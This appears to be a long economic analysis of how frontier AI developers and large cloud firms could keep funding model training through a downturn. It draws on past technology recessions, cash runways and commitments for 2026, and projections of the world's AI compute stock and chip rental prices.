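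| Apple | $0.8bn → $1.8bn | 3.3% → 2.7% | $0.7bn → $2.0bn |

At three of these companies, R&D's share of revenue was almost exactly the same before and after the crisis. This suggests that managers set research budgets as a rough proportion of sales, which fits what happened at Lucent and Cisco. Apple's share fell only because the iPhone made its sales grow even faster than its R&D spending.

Microsoft's revenue fell by 3% in fiscal 2009, and the company announced up to 5,000 job cuts, some of them in R&D. Its research spending still rose by 10% that year, then fell by 3% the next. Intel's R&D spending fell by 1% in 2009, while its revenue fell by 7%. That February, Intel also promised to spend $7 billion over two years on American factories for its next generation of chips.

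In 2009 Google increased its R&D spending by 2% but cut capital expenditure by 66%, from $2.4 billion to $810 million. Its revenue grew by 9% that year, and it ended the year with more than $24 billion in cash and securities, so it was not short of money. In 2010 it spent $4 billion on capital projects, so it had delayed most of the spending it cut in 2009 rather than cancelled it.

In this recession, unlike the last one, Cisco saved money on travel and meetings instead of R&D. It spent $5.2 billion on R&D in fiscal 2009. Its managers said they wanted to avoid company-wide layoffs, which would have affected product development. The choice was also easier than in 2002 because Cisco's sales fell by less than 10% in fiscal 2009.

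### 2022: higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom

In 2022, interest rates rose, advertisers spent more cautiously, and technology companies found they had hired too many people during the pandemic. Meta lost almost two-thirds of its market value that year.

| Firm | R&D, 2021 → 2024 | R&D share of revenue | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $24.7bn → $43.9bn | 20.9% → 26.7% | $18.6bn → $37.3bn |
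| Alphabet | $31.6bn → $49.3bn | 12.3% → 14.1% | $24.6bn → $52.5bn |
| Amazon | $56.1bn → $88.5bn | 11.9% → 13.9% | $61.1bn → $83.0bn |
| Microsoft | $20.7bn → $29.5bn | 12.3% → 12.0% | $20.6bn → $44.5bn |

Amazon's figure covers a broader category, including some of the cost of running its computer systems. The AI boom was well under way by 2024, so the table reflects the recovery more than the downturn. Spending in 2023 better shows how these companies acted under pressure.

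None of the four cut total R&D spending in 2023, though all laid off thousands of people. Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts in January, and its R&D spending rose by 15% over the year. Severance pay for researchers and engineers counts as an R&D expense, so it accounts for part of that increase. Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts the same month and, within a week, a new investment of several billion dollars in OpenAI. Investments in other companies don't count as R&D spending, so Microsoft's R&D figures leave out one of its most important research decisions.

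Capital expenditure fell by 17% at Amazon, which had built too many warehouses during the pandemic, and by 13% at Meta. It rose slightly at Alphabet and by 18% at Microsoft.

Meta moved more money between projects than its spending totals suggest. Its revenue fell by 1% in 2022, but it raised R&D spending by 43% and borrowed $10 billion in its first bond sale. In November it laid off 11,000 people, about 13% of its staff, and in March 2023 it announced another 10,000 job cuts. It also canceled several data center projects, writing off $1.3 billion of work on them, to switch to a new design better suited to AI. By the end of 2023 Meta had 22% fewer employees than a year earlier, yet its R&D spending had grown by 9%.

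AI benefited from this. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff in March 2023 that advancing AI was the company's largest single investment. Meta also kept funding virtual reality, and the division responsible for it lost $16.1 billion in 2023, up from $13.7 billion the year before. The company saved money by cutting recruiters, middle managers, offices and lower-priority projects. Like several of its rivals, it also cut some trust and safety staff. Firms could move money toward AI in the same way during a bust that hit all of technology, but if the bust began with disappointing returns from AI, managers would have a reason to move money away from it, as Lucent did with optical equipment.

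### Why companies cut research in recessions at all

Total business R&D tends to rise in booms and fall in recessions. In theory, a recession is a good time to do research, because engineers who aren't busy filling orders can work on new products with little loss of sales. Economists offer two main explanations for why R&D falls instead, and they have different implications for AI.

One reason companies cut research in a downturn is that they can't get the money. Philippe Aghion and four co-authors tested this in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (2012), using records of about 13,000 French firms from 1993 to 2004. They identified firms with credit trouble from a central bank register of missed payments to suppliers, and measured how R&D, as a share of each firm's total investment, moved with its sales. At firms without credit trouble, the share rose when sales were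 weak. The tighter a firm's credit, the more this pattern weakened or reversed. The effect appeared only in industries that relied heavily on outside finance or had few physical assets to pledge to lenders. Firms with tight credit also failed to make up in good years for what they had cut in bad ones, so repeated short periods of tight credit could leave them permanently behind.

This study measured the share of investment that went to research, which can rise even when research spending is being cut. Google fits the pattern for firms with easy credit, with R&D rising from 47% of its combined R&D and capital spending in 2007 to 78% in 2009. But the share also rose at Nortel, from 66% in 2000 to 92% in 2003, even though its lenders were pressing it hard. Nortel had far more factory capacity than it needed, so it had almost no reason to invest in equipment. After overbuilding, capital spending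 can fall so far that research looks protected even when it has fallen by almost half.

Gadi Barlevy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argued in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007) that companies would concentrate research in booms even if they could borrow freely. A company earns most from an invention before rivals copy it, so it wants those early sales to come when customers are spending. In a hypothetical example, a product costs $50 million to develop in a boom and $45 million in a recession. Before rivals catch up, it earns $100 million if it launches in a boom and $60 million if it launches in a recession. The company therefore makes $50 million by developing it in the boom and $15 million by developing it in the recession. Doing the research in the recession, when it costs less, would usually be better for society, which keeps benefiting from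 the invention long after the inventor's profits end.

Barlevy's explanation would apply strongly to frontier AI if rivals can match a new model within months. Even a developer with plenty of cash might then slow down in a bust, because its short time with the best model would be worth less. Intel is a counterexample. It kept spending through two slumps because it expected demand to recover by the time its next chips were ready, and because falling behind would have badly hurt its business.

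The closest study to the present case is *Financing Innovation and Growth* (2009) by James Brown, Steven Fazzari and Bruce Petersen. American business R&D rose from 1.4% of GDP in 1994 to a record of about 1.9% in 2000, then fell. The study examined how much of the rise and fall depended on the supply of money. It followed about 1,300 listed high-technology firms from 1990 to 2004 and estimated how each firm's R&D responded to its cash flow and to the money it raised by selling shares. It controlled for each firm's past R&D and sales, because promising research can attract investors as well as depend on them.

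"Financing Innovation and Growth: Cash Flow, External Equity, and the 1990s R&D Boom" found that cash flow and share sales had large effects on R&D at young firms, those listed for 15 years or less, and no significant effects at mature ones. The effects at young firms were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the 1990s boom in national R&D. Young firms relied on shares rather than loans because a lender can't repossess a failed research project.

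If the same division between large and young firms holds today, a bust would hardly affect research at Microsoft or Alphabet and would hit OpenAI and Anthropic much harder. But those two differ from the young firms of the 1990s. Anthropic has more revenue in a single quarter than most of those firms ever had. Lenders will also finance its chips because they can repossess them, so its research depends on both credit and equity markets.

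### Why AI research may be less protected

The R&D that companies protected in these downturns was mostly salaries. Microsoft's *Accounting Policies* for 2003 describe R&D expenses as payroll, benefits and other costs that depend on the number of employees. Companies have good reasons to keep paying researchers through a slump, because those who leave take their knowledge with them, perhaps to a competitor, and their replacements need time to learn.

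Few of these reasons apply to chips. A company that delays buying them for a year loses a year's use, but it can then buy newer ones, perhaps at a lower price. Google also records chips for its own AI lab as capital expenditure, and only their yearly depreciation later appears as R&D. If 2009 were repeated, with R&D up by 2% and capital expenditure down by two-thirds, support for research would look steady, but the lab would have about the same number of researchers and many fewer new chips than planned.

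A developer that rents its chips, by contrast, counts the rent for research computing as R&D from the start, so its R&D budget includes most of what its research needs. But its rental contracts are long, so it may have to cut salaries or experiments that need extra computing power before it can cut rent. The record of 2001 to 2023 gives little indication of what such a developer would do, because none of the companies in the tables rented most of its research equipment.

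The three downturns differed most in what had been overbuilt. In 2001 it was phone networks, and much of their fiber lay unused for years. In 2008 it was housing. By 2022 the technology giants had hired too many people and Amazon had too many warehouses, but their data centers were not the main problem. Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft together spent about $173 billion on R&D and $150 billion on capital expenditure in their 2022 financial years. They plan nearly five times as much capital expenditure for 2026. If this turns out to be too much, their position will be closer to that of the phone companies in 2001 than to their own in any of the three downturns. A 40% cut, like the one that ruined Lucent's sales, would still leave their capital expenditure at about $440 billion a year, almost three times its 2022 level.

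## Which developers could keep paying for training runs

How long a developer can keep training models after investors stop funding it depends on how much money it has and how quickly that money runs down:

months of funding = (cash + committed funding) ÷ net cash spent per month

Committed funding is money that banks or investors have already signed for, such as an unused credit line, and excludes investment rounds that a company only hopes to close. Net cash spent is everything the company pays out, including for chips and buildings, minus what its customers pay it. A developer with $30 billion that spends $2 billion a month more than it receives can last 15 months. A developer that receives more than it spends can last as long as its customers stay.

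The result is only a starting point, because a company in trouble would cut its spending. A developer that has 12 months of funding and can cancel half its costs may well be safer than one that has 18 months of funding but is contractually bound to pay all of its costs.

### OpenAI

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter.

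An operating loss is not the same as cash spent, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) points out. Companies often record a cost months before or after they pay it. The adjusted loss also leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, but that costs OpenAI no cash. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) gives a separate, unverified estimate that OpenAI will use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. That is $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion a month, roughly in line with the third-quarter loss of $3.6 billion a month.

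OpenAI is still private and doesn't publish its cash balance, so outsiders can't work out how many months its money will last. But at this rate $10 billion lasts about three months, and OpenAI would need to start with $40 billion to $45 billion in cash to get through a year without new investors.

Raising that money has become harder. In October OpenAI was seeking up to $30 billion from Coatue, an investment firm, and investors in the United Arab Emirates, and had lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at that valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). In December, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had extended the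 round. The full $20 billion would cover five or six months. OpenAI has also put off any stock market listing until 2027 (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*), so until then it depends on private investors and lenders.

OpenAI could keep paying for training runs at a much lower valuation, as long as investors were still willing to buy its shares at a reasonable price. At $1.25 trillion, it can raise $45 billion, the cash it needs for a year, by selling less than 4% of the company. If its value fell by three-quarters, it would have to sell about 14%, which existing shareholders would dislike but could tolerate.

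### Anthropic

Anthropic's operations brought in more than enough cash to cover its capital spending in the first half of 2026. They generated $3.93 billion, and the company spent $482 million on capital projects, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion, as calculated from the company's filing in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Mills instead says that cash flow turned positive in the third quarter. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was only $1.62 billion, so the cash probably included interest and money owed on bills that were not yet due.

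In the third quarter, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of almost $17 billion. The company attributed the loss to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Excluding stock pay and donations, it made a profit of about $2.5 billion. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was not a cash loss. It arose because Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules count a rise in the value of those shares as a cost.

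Anthropic had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and a credit line at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). On November 19 it completed the largest initial public offering in history, raising another $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares were offered at $83 and closed their first day at just over $97. The main American stock indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors were still willing to fund a leading developer in a bad market, at least one with positive cash flow.

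Together these sums come to about $228 billion. Because its cash flow is positive, Anthropic could on paper fund itself indefinitely, but its bills are about to rise steeply. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) lists $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion due through 2030. If the $447.5 billion includes the $69.8 billion, the payments after the first year average nearly $10 billion a month, about three times what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter.

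The table below estimates how long $228 billion would last from October 2026 if Anthropic met every commitment, signed no new ones and raised no more money. It assumes other cash costs stay at about $18 billion a year, their rate in the third quarter.

| Yearly revenue | Cash used in the first year | Money runs out after |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter rate ($68 billion) | $20 billion | About 4 years |
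| Falls by a third ($45 billion) | $43 billion | About 3 years |
| Falls to zero | $88 billion | About 2 years |

The estimates could be too low, because about $213.8 billion of the commitments either give Anthropic termination rights or depend on unmet conditions. They could also be too high, because Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts with no fixed amount, and banks might withdraw a credit line if its revenue were collapsing. Still, even in an extreme bust, Anthropic would have a couple of years to renegotiate, and OpenAI might have a few months.

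### What a developer can cut and what it must pay

Many of Anthropic's contracts are take-or-pay, so it owes the money even if it leaves the computers idle. Tully counts seven large compute contracts worth $630 billion, and 70% of that value is non-cancellable. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, just over 1% of what Anthropic has committed to its suppliers.

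The easiest cost for Anthropic to cut is the computing power it rents at short notice, which made up about half of its compute bill in the third quarter and costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Some large deals also initially allowed early termination. Anthropic's original contract with SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, required it to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *meet the father of claude*.

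Anthropic is replacing short-term rentals with long-term capacity, and in some data centers it plans to buy the chips itself. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company's purchase commitments grew from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion by September 2026. The shift makes each unit of computing power cheaper, but Anthropic would have fewer costs it could cut in a 2028 bust than in one in early 2027.

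OpenAI has less time to cut its costs and would need to cut them by more. To break even on its third-quarter revenue, it would have had to cut more than half of its cash costs. Spending less on marketing and free users would help, but compute accounts for about 60% of those costs, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $50 billion for 2026, or $12.5 billion a quarter. OpenAI therefore could not close the gap without using much less computing power or earning much more from it.

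### Turning research compute into revenue

A developer can earn more from its existing computing power by moving it from research to serving customers, since the same chips can often do either job and the developer pays for them either way. On this argument, a frontier developer loses money mainly because it is growing. It sets its research budget for the customers it expects next year, so if growth stopped, it would need less research relative to its sales and could become profitable within months.

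Take an invented developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute and $3 billion on everything else.

| Situation | Research compute | Compute for customers | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $6 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion | −$3 billion |
| Moves $2 billion to customers, who buy it all | $4 billion | $6 billion | $15 billion | +$2 billion |
| Moves $2 billion to customers, who buy no more | $4 billion | $6 billion | $10 billion | −$3 billion |
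| Revenue falls by a third, no move | $6 billion | $4 billion | $6.7 billion | −$6.3 billion |

The move works only if customers will buy the extra capacity at close to today's prices. Otherwise, the developer has given up a third of its research and still has the same loss. If revenue falls by a third, even canceling all research compute would not quite let the developer break even, and it might not be able to cancel under its contracts.

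Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026 and earned almost $7 of revenue for each of those dollars. Kahn puts its spending on computing for research and development at $9.7 billion, but that figure probably includes salaries and other research costs, because Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense for those six months was $8.9 billion. If so, roughly $6.5 billion of compute went to research and other uses besides serving paying customers. Moving a tenth of that compute to paying customers could have added more than $4 billion of revenue, if there had been enough demand.

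To cover its costs in the third quarter, OpenAI would have had to roughly double its revenue without spending more. By the end of the quarter, its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, or $12.5 billion a quarter. Revenue at that rate, with costs unchanged, would close about 25% of the gap.

There is some evidence that developers could find buyers for their research capacity. Deutscher attributes Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals to higher demand for computing hardware than the company had planned for. But prices are falling. Lower prices on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI cut prices aggressively to win back business. Selling research capacity could rescue one company, but in an industry-wide bust every developer short of cash would try to sell to the same customers at once,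 which might only push prices down.

Giving up research also affects a company's later sales, as Anthropic's slower growth in the summer suggests. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates much of AI research, which takes a lot of compute. A developer could probably rely on sales of its existing models for some months. After that, customers would start leaving for a better model from a company that had continued its research, and the demand that made giving up research profitable would shrink.

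### The largest firms have less spare cash than they did

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can pay for AI with profits from advertising, shopping and software. But according to Fitzgerald's figures, only Microsoft had cash left over after capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
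|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | Negative | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | Positive | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | Negative | $135–145 billion |

Their combined twelve-month free cash flow fell by $88 billion in that quarter, and another fall of that size would make it negative.

Alphabet had a cash shortfall of $3 billion a month in the third quarter. At that rate, the $85 billion from its announced sale of new shares would last 28 months. But its spending plans imply capital expenditure of $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. If its operations bring in the same cash as in the third quarter, the shortfall will grow to between $7 billion and $10 billion a month, and the $85 billion will last 8 to 12 months. This is probably a slight underestimate, because a European fine and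 the cost of building up stocks of TPUs for sale reduced third-quarter operating cash.

Months of funding mean something different for Alphabet than for OpenAI, because Alphabet could end its shortfall by building less. Its operations brought in about $42 billion in the third quarter, before capital expenditure. If it had halved its spending on chips and buildings that quarter, it would have had almost $17 billion left over. Training also takes only a small part of the total. Spending $5 billion a year on final training runs, near the top of the rough range for Anthropic, would equal about 2.5% of Alphabet's planned capital expenditure for 2026.

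Alphabet has less freedom to cut spending than you would expect from its profits. It has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, including inventory and energy, and has another $152 billion in leases that haven't started and similar obligations. The purchases alone equal more than four years of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate.

Amazon's managers say they can fund their plan, which includes spending "meaningfully more" in 2027. Meta has the least outside income from AI. It told investors that its Muse models need a lot of computing power to run, and that it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If that takes longer, Meta will have to cover the cost with advertising revenue and the $95 billion of new shares it plans to sell.

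### SpaceX and the Chinese developers

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June. That would last about 20 months at OpenAI's rate of spending, but SpaceX also needs money for rockets and satellites. Its AI division earns income by renting chips to Anthropic, a rival. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would lose at least $15 billion a year, based on the original price, but could use those chips to train its own models.

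Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for AI out of online shopping, games and advertising, much as Meta does. Chinese start-ups have far less money, but their costs have also been tiny by American standards. Z.ai's research compute cost $216 million in the year to June 2025, an amount OpenAI now spends in less than two days. These companies rely more on investors in China and Hong Kong than on American bond buyers, and because of American export controls, they often run short of chips before money. An American credit squeeze would therefore hurt them less directly, and might even help them if it left more chips available in places where they can rent them.

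### Developers and cloud companies depend on each other

In 2025 OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The figures come from an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Anthropic has spread its business across more suppliers. It has committed $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, and its deals with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX are each worth more than $100 billion. Leases with Google and Broadcom make up nearly a third of its total commitments.

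These contracts are future sales for the suppliers. Anthropic's payments over the next year and OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 add up to about $120 billion, a sixth of what the four largest cloud and internet companies plan to spend on capital projects this year. Not all of it goes to those four, but the comparison gives an idea of how much of that spending depends on two customers, one of which loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. Suppliers also have to spend money before their customers pay them. Google's inventory of TPUs for sale reduced its cash flow in the third quarter.

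In a bust, a cloud company could cut off a developer that stopped paying, but it would then have to find another customer for an enormous amount of computing power when few companies were expanding. It might do better to lower its prices, wait for payment or accept shares instead. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can wait for payment because they own so many of their data centers. They also own stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI, and those stakes would lose value if the developer failed.

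It is harder for a chip owner to accept late rent when that rent repays outside lenders, as it does for Anthropic's chips from Broadcom. The same is true of a neocloud with loans of its own. As developers move toward this kind of financing, they get more computing power but lose some of the leniency a rich chip owner might have given them.

Anthropic also depends on Google more than Google depends on Anthropic. Google would lose a large customer if Anthropic failed, but it would keep its data centers, which its own AI lab could use. If Google stopped supplying Anthropic, Anthropic would have to replace the chips within weeks or serve fewer customers. Anthropic has some protection because it has several suppliers. OpenAI had much less of this protection in 2025.

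### A ranking under three kinds of bust

The list below ranks the American developers by how easily each could keep paying for frontier training in three cases. In the first, nobody can sell new shares or bonds for a year. In the second, spending on chips and data centers halves across the industry. In the third, AI revenue falls by a third and stays there, but credit remains available.

| Rank | Credit closes for a year | Capital spending halves | AI revenue falls by a third |
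|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microsoft | Alphabet | Microsoft |
| 2 | Anthropic | Meta | Alphabet |
| 3 | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta |
| 4 | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon |
| 5 | Meta | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 6 | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| 7 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

The ranking of the four giants is a matter of judgment, because any of them could pay for training in all three cases if its managers wanted to. Large Chinese companies would probably rank near Meta, and the start-ups nearer the bottom.

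If developers could no longer borrow, Microsoft and Anthropic could go a year with hardly any change to their plans. Alphabet could have balanced its third-quarter budget by cutting capital expenditure by 18%, but it would have to cut its fourth-quarter plans by a third or more. OpenAI would need at least $40 billion already in hand, or help from its suppliers.

Halving capital expenditure would improve the finances of the companies that own chips, so Alphabet moves to the top of the ranking. Meta is second because it has fewer outside customers to supply than Microsoft or Amazon, which would have to divide scarce new capacity between their own labs and companies such as OpenAI. Anthropic has the money to bid for chips, but late deliveries could hold it back. OpenAI would bid against Anthropic with less cash.

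A fall in AI revenue does the most harm to companies that sell little else. Anthropic could last about three years, on the estimate above. If OpenAI's costs stayed the same, its yearly shortfall would grow from about $44 billion to $57 billion, and its weaker results would give investors less reason to cover it. SpaceX has other businesses but could lose the rent Anthropic pays it.

Even the lowest-ranked developers would probably not stop training right away. Final training runs are a small part of research spending, and a company that needs a better model to win back customers and investors would pay for its training before almost anything else.

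## The computing power that would remain after a bust

How long the world's stock of computing power could keep growing after a bust depends on how many chips arrive each year and how many their owners retire:

next year's compute = this year's compute − retired chips + (spending × compute per dollar)

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents sold. Buyers therefore added about 13.3 million that year, two-thirds of the total. A dollar buys roughly 30% more compute each year. If buyers had retired nothing and spent the same amount in 2026, they would have added about 17.3 million, increasing the stock by 87%. With half the spending, they would have added about 8.7 million, increasing it by 43%.

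Spending rose steeply in 2026. Chipmakers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. At Epoch AI's growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, buyers would add about 33 million in 2026, including 9 million in the third quarter, and end the year with about 53 million. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in that quarter. That would be 22% of the projected total for the quarter, the same share that Google's chips had at the end of 2025.

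If buyers repeated their 2026 spending in 2027, they would add 43 million and the stock would grow by 81%. If they halved their spending, it would grow by about 40%. If chip performance per dollar improved by only 15%, flat spending would still increase the stock by 72%. Improvement could plausibly be that slow, because some past gains came from doing arithmetic with less precise numbers, and developers can't reduce precision much further.

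"Flat spending" is also ambiguous when spending has been rising all year. If buyers spent the same total in 2027 as in 2026, their average quarterly spending would be about 20% lower than in the last quarter of 2026. If they instead kept up the fourth-quarter pace for all of 2027, the stock would double.

### How long growth could outlast the money

Chip retirements would hardly matter at first, because only about 1.7 million of the 53 million H100-equivalents date from before 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out of its totals for this reason. Retirements would matter much more in a long bust, once the many chips bought in 2025 and 2026 reached the end of their useful lives.

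The table below assumes that owners retire every chip in the fourth year after purchase and that compute per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year. The figures are in millions of H100-equivalents, starting from 53 million at the end of 2026.

| Yearly spending from 2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as 2026 | 94 | 145 | 205 | 266 |
| Half | 73 | 96 | 119 | 133 |
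| One-tenth | 56 | 56 | 50 | 27 |
| None | 51 | 46 | 33 | 0 |

Spending would have to fall by about 96% for the stock of computing power to shrink in 2027. By 2030, buyers would need to spend about 35% of the 2026 total just to replace the chips they bought in 2026. A cut of 90%, about as deep as Nortel's between 2000 and 2003, would leave the stock roughly level for two years and then halve it. The last two rows probably understate the stock in 2030, since owners who couldn't buy new chips would have good reason to keep the old ones.

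These figures count chips sold, which take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that 12 million to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. With the same delays, 33 million to 42 million would be running at the end of 2026, and another 11 million to 20 million would be waiting to be installed. If every chipmaker stopped selling in January 2027, running compute could still grow by 27% to 62% as owners installed the chips they had already bought.

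### How much frontier developers could take over

Frontier developers could also grow by taking a larger share of existing compute. In September, Epoch AI published separate estimates for the five developers with the most compute.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
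| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the world's running compute if installation takes one quarter and 51% if it takes two. Epoch AI's conclusion that they probably used less than half therefore depends partly on how long installation takes.

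The rest went to smaller model developers, companies serving open-weight models, and systems for making images, studying biology, controlling robots or choosing what people see online. Only some of these users would give up their chips in a bust. Roughly half of Meta's chips supported its recommendation systems in mid-2025, according to outside estimates, and Meta credits those systems with much of a 30% rise in the time people spend on Instagram videos. Meta would be unlikely to give up chips that bring in advertising money. A start-up training a model that nobody pays for would give up its chips much sooner.

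Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows that a developer can take over a rival's compute. It covered all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. But long contracts tie up much of the world's other capacity, and Epoch AI warns that buying out the current users could be difficult and expensive.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of running compute at the end of 2025. If each quadrupled its compute in 2026, roughly the pace Epoch AI expected in May, they would end the year with nearly 12 million of about 42 million H100-equivalents, or 28%. If they quadrupled it again in 2027 and the industry kept growing as before, they would need about 44% of the world's running compute. If the industry halved its spending instead, they would need about 70%, and everyone else would have a third less compute than at the end of 2026.

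No developer can keep growing at its usual pace for long. Without a bust, by the autumn of 2029 the two companies would need more compute than the whole world had running. If spending halved in 2027 and stayed at that level, they would reach that point in the spring of 2028. The spare capacity could therefore let a well-funded developer grow at its usual pace for about a year, but probably not two, after the industry cut back.

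### Orders that companies have already placed

Buyers have already committed to much of the next few years' spending. Only part of Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments is for chips. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as saying it put about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, or roughly $33 billion. If only a quarter of the $924 billion were for such equipment, that share would pay for about 21 months of purchases at the third-quarter rate.

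Meta's leases on its Texas and Louisiana data centers, which have an expected combined cost of $41 billion, begin in 2028 and 2029. A bust in 2027 would not by itself cancel either lease.

Some of the largest totals are plans rather than orders. Broadcom's more than 20 gigawatts of chips are for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. That would be about six times the capacity the two companies had at the end of 2025. At the price of Anthropic's first leased gigawatt, 20 gigawatts of chips would cost about $690 billion. Anthropic's two financing deals total $97.5 billion, about a seventh of that. If credit tightened, the chips already financed would still be on their way, but most of the rest would be in doubt.

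### How long a chip stays useful

AI chips probably last three to six years in service, according to Epoch AI, but they are used for frontier training for a shorter time. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training compute. For five chip designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years.

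Five designs are a small sample, and all of them aged while the supply of better chips was growing. Developers stop using old chips mainly because new ones do the same work for less money and electricity. If few new chips arrived after a bust, the old ones would stay competitive for longer, so the four-year life in the table above would probably be too short.

Scarcity had the same effect in 2026. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay on the state of AI in the second quarter, describes how rents for four-year-old H100s rose sharply after a long decline, because customers wanted every chip they could get. Epoch AI reported that hourly chip prices rose about 30% between January and May.

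Rents held up in the autumn too, while credit was tightening. A transaction index put the H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53, so anyone tracking only advertised prices would overstate what customers pay and might miss early discounts in a downturn. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put two newer Nvidia chips at $9.52 and $10.85 an hour. The H100's price also rose that week, though one week is little evidence of a trend.

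Rents can be high during a credit squeeze because companies build less while customers still want the compute that exists. Rents should fall only if customers leave or too many new chips arrive. A developer with cash would therefore pay more for extra compute in a bust that began with lenders than in one that began with falling AI revenue.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a reason to expect buyers for any computing capacity that failing companies release. It estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. The demand estimate is highly uncertain because it relies on indirect measures, such as Google's token counts and spending by engineers at a few companies. It also reflects prices and budgets during a boom, so it is much better evidence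 of what would happen in a credit squeeze than in a bust where customers stop paying.

### When owners would switch chips off

The owner of a chip should keep running it as long as the rental income exceeds the extra cost of running it. The purchase price, the loan payments and the rent on the building don't affect this decision, because switching the chip off doesn't recover them.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts a chip's power draw at full load at around 1,000 watts, and a data center typically draws about twice as much as its chips. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 20 cents an hour per chip. If staff, repairs and network connections cost another 30 cents, the owner of an H100 covers these costs at a rent of 50 cents an hour, 82% below the October rent.

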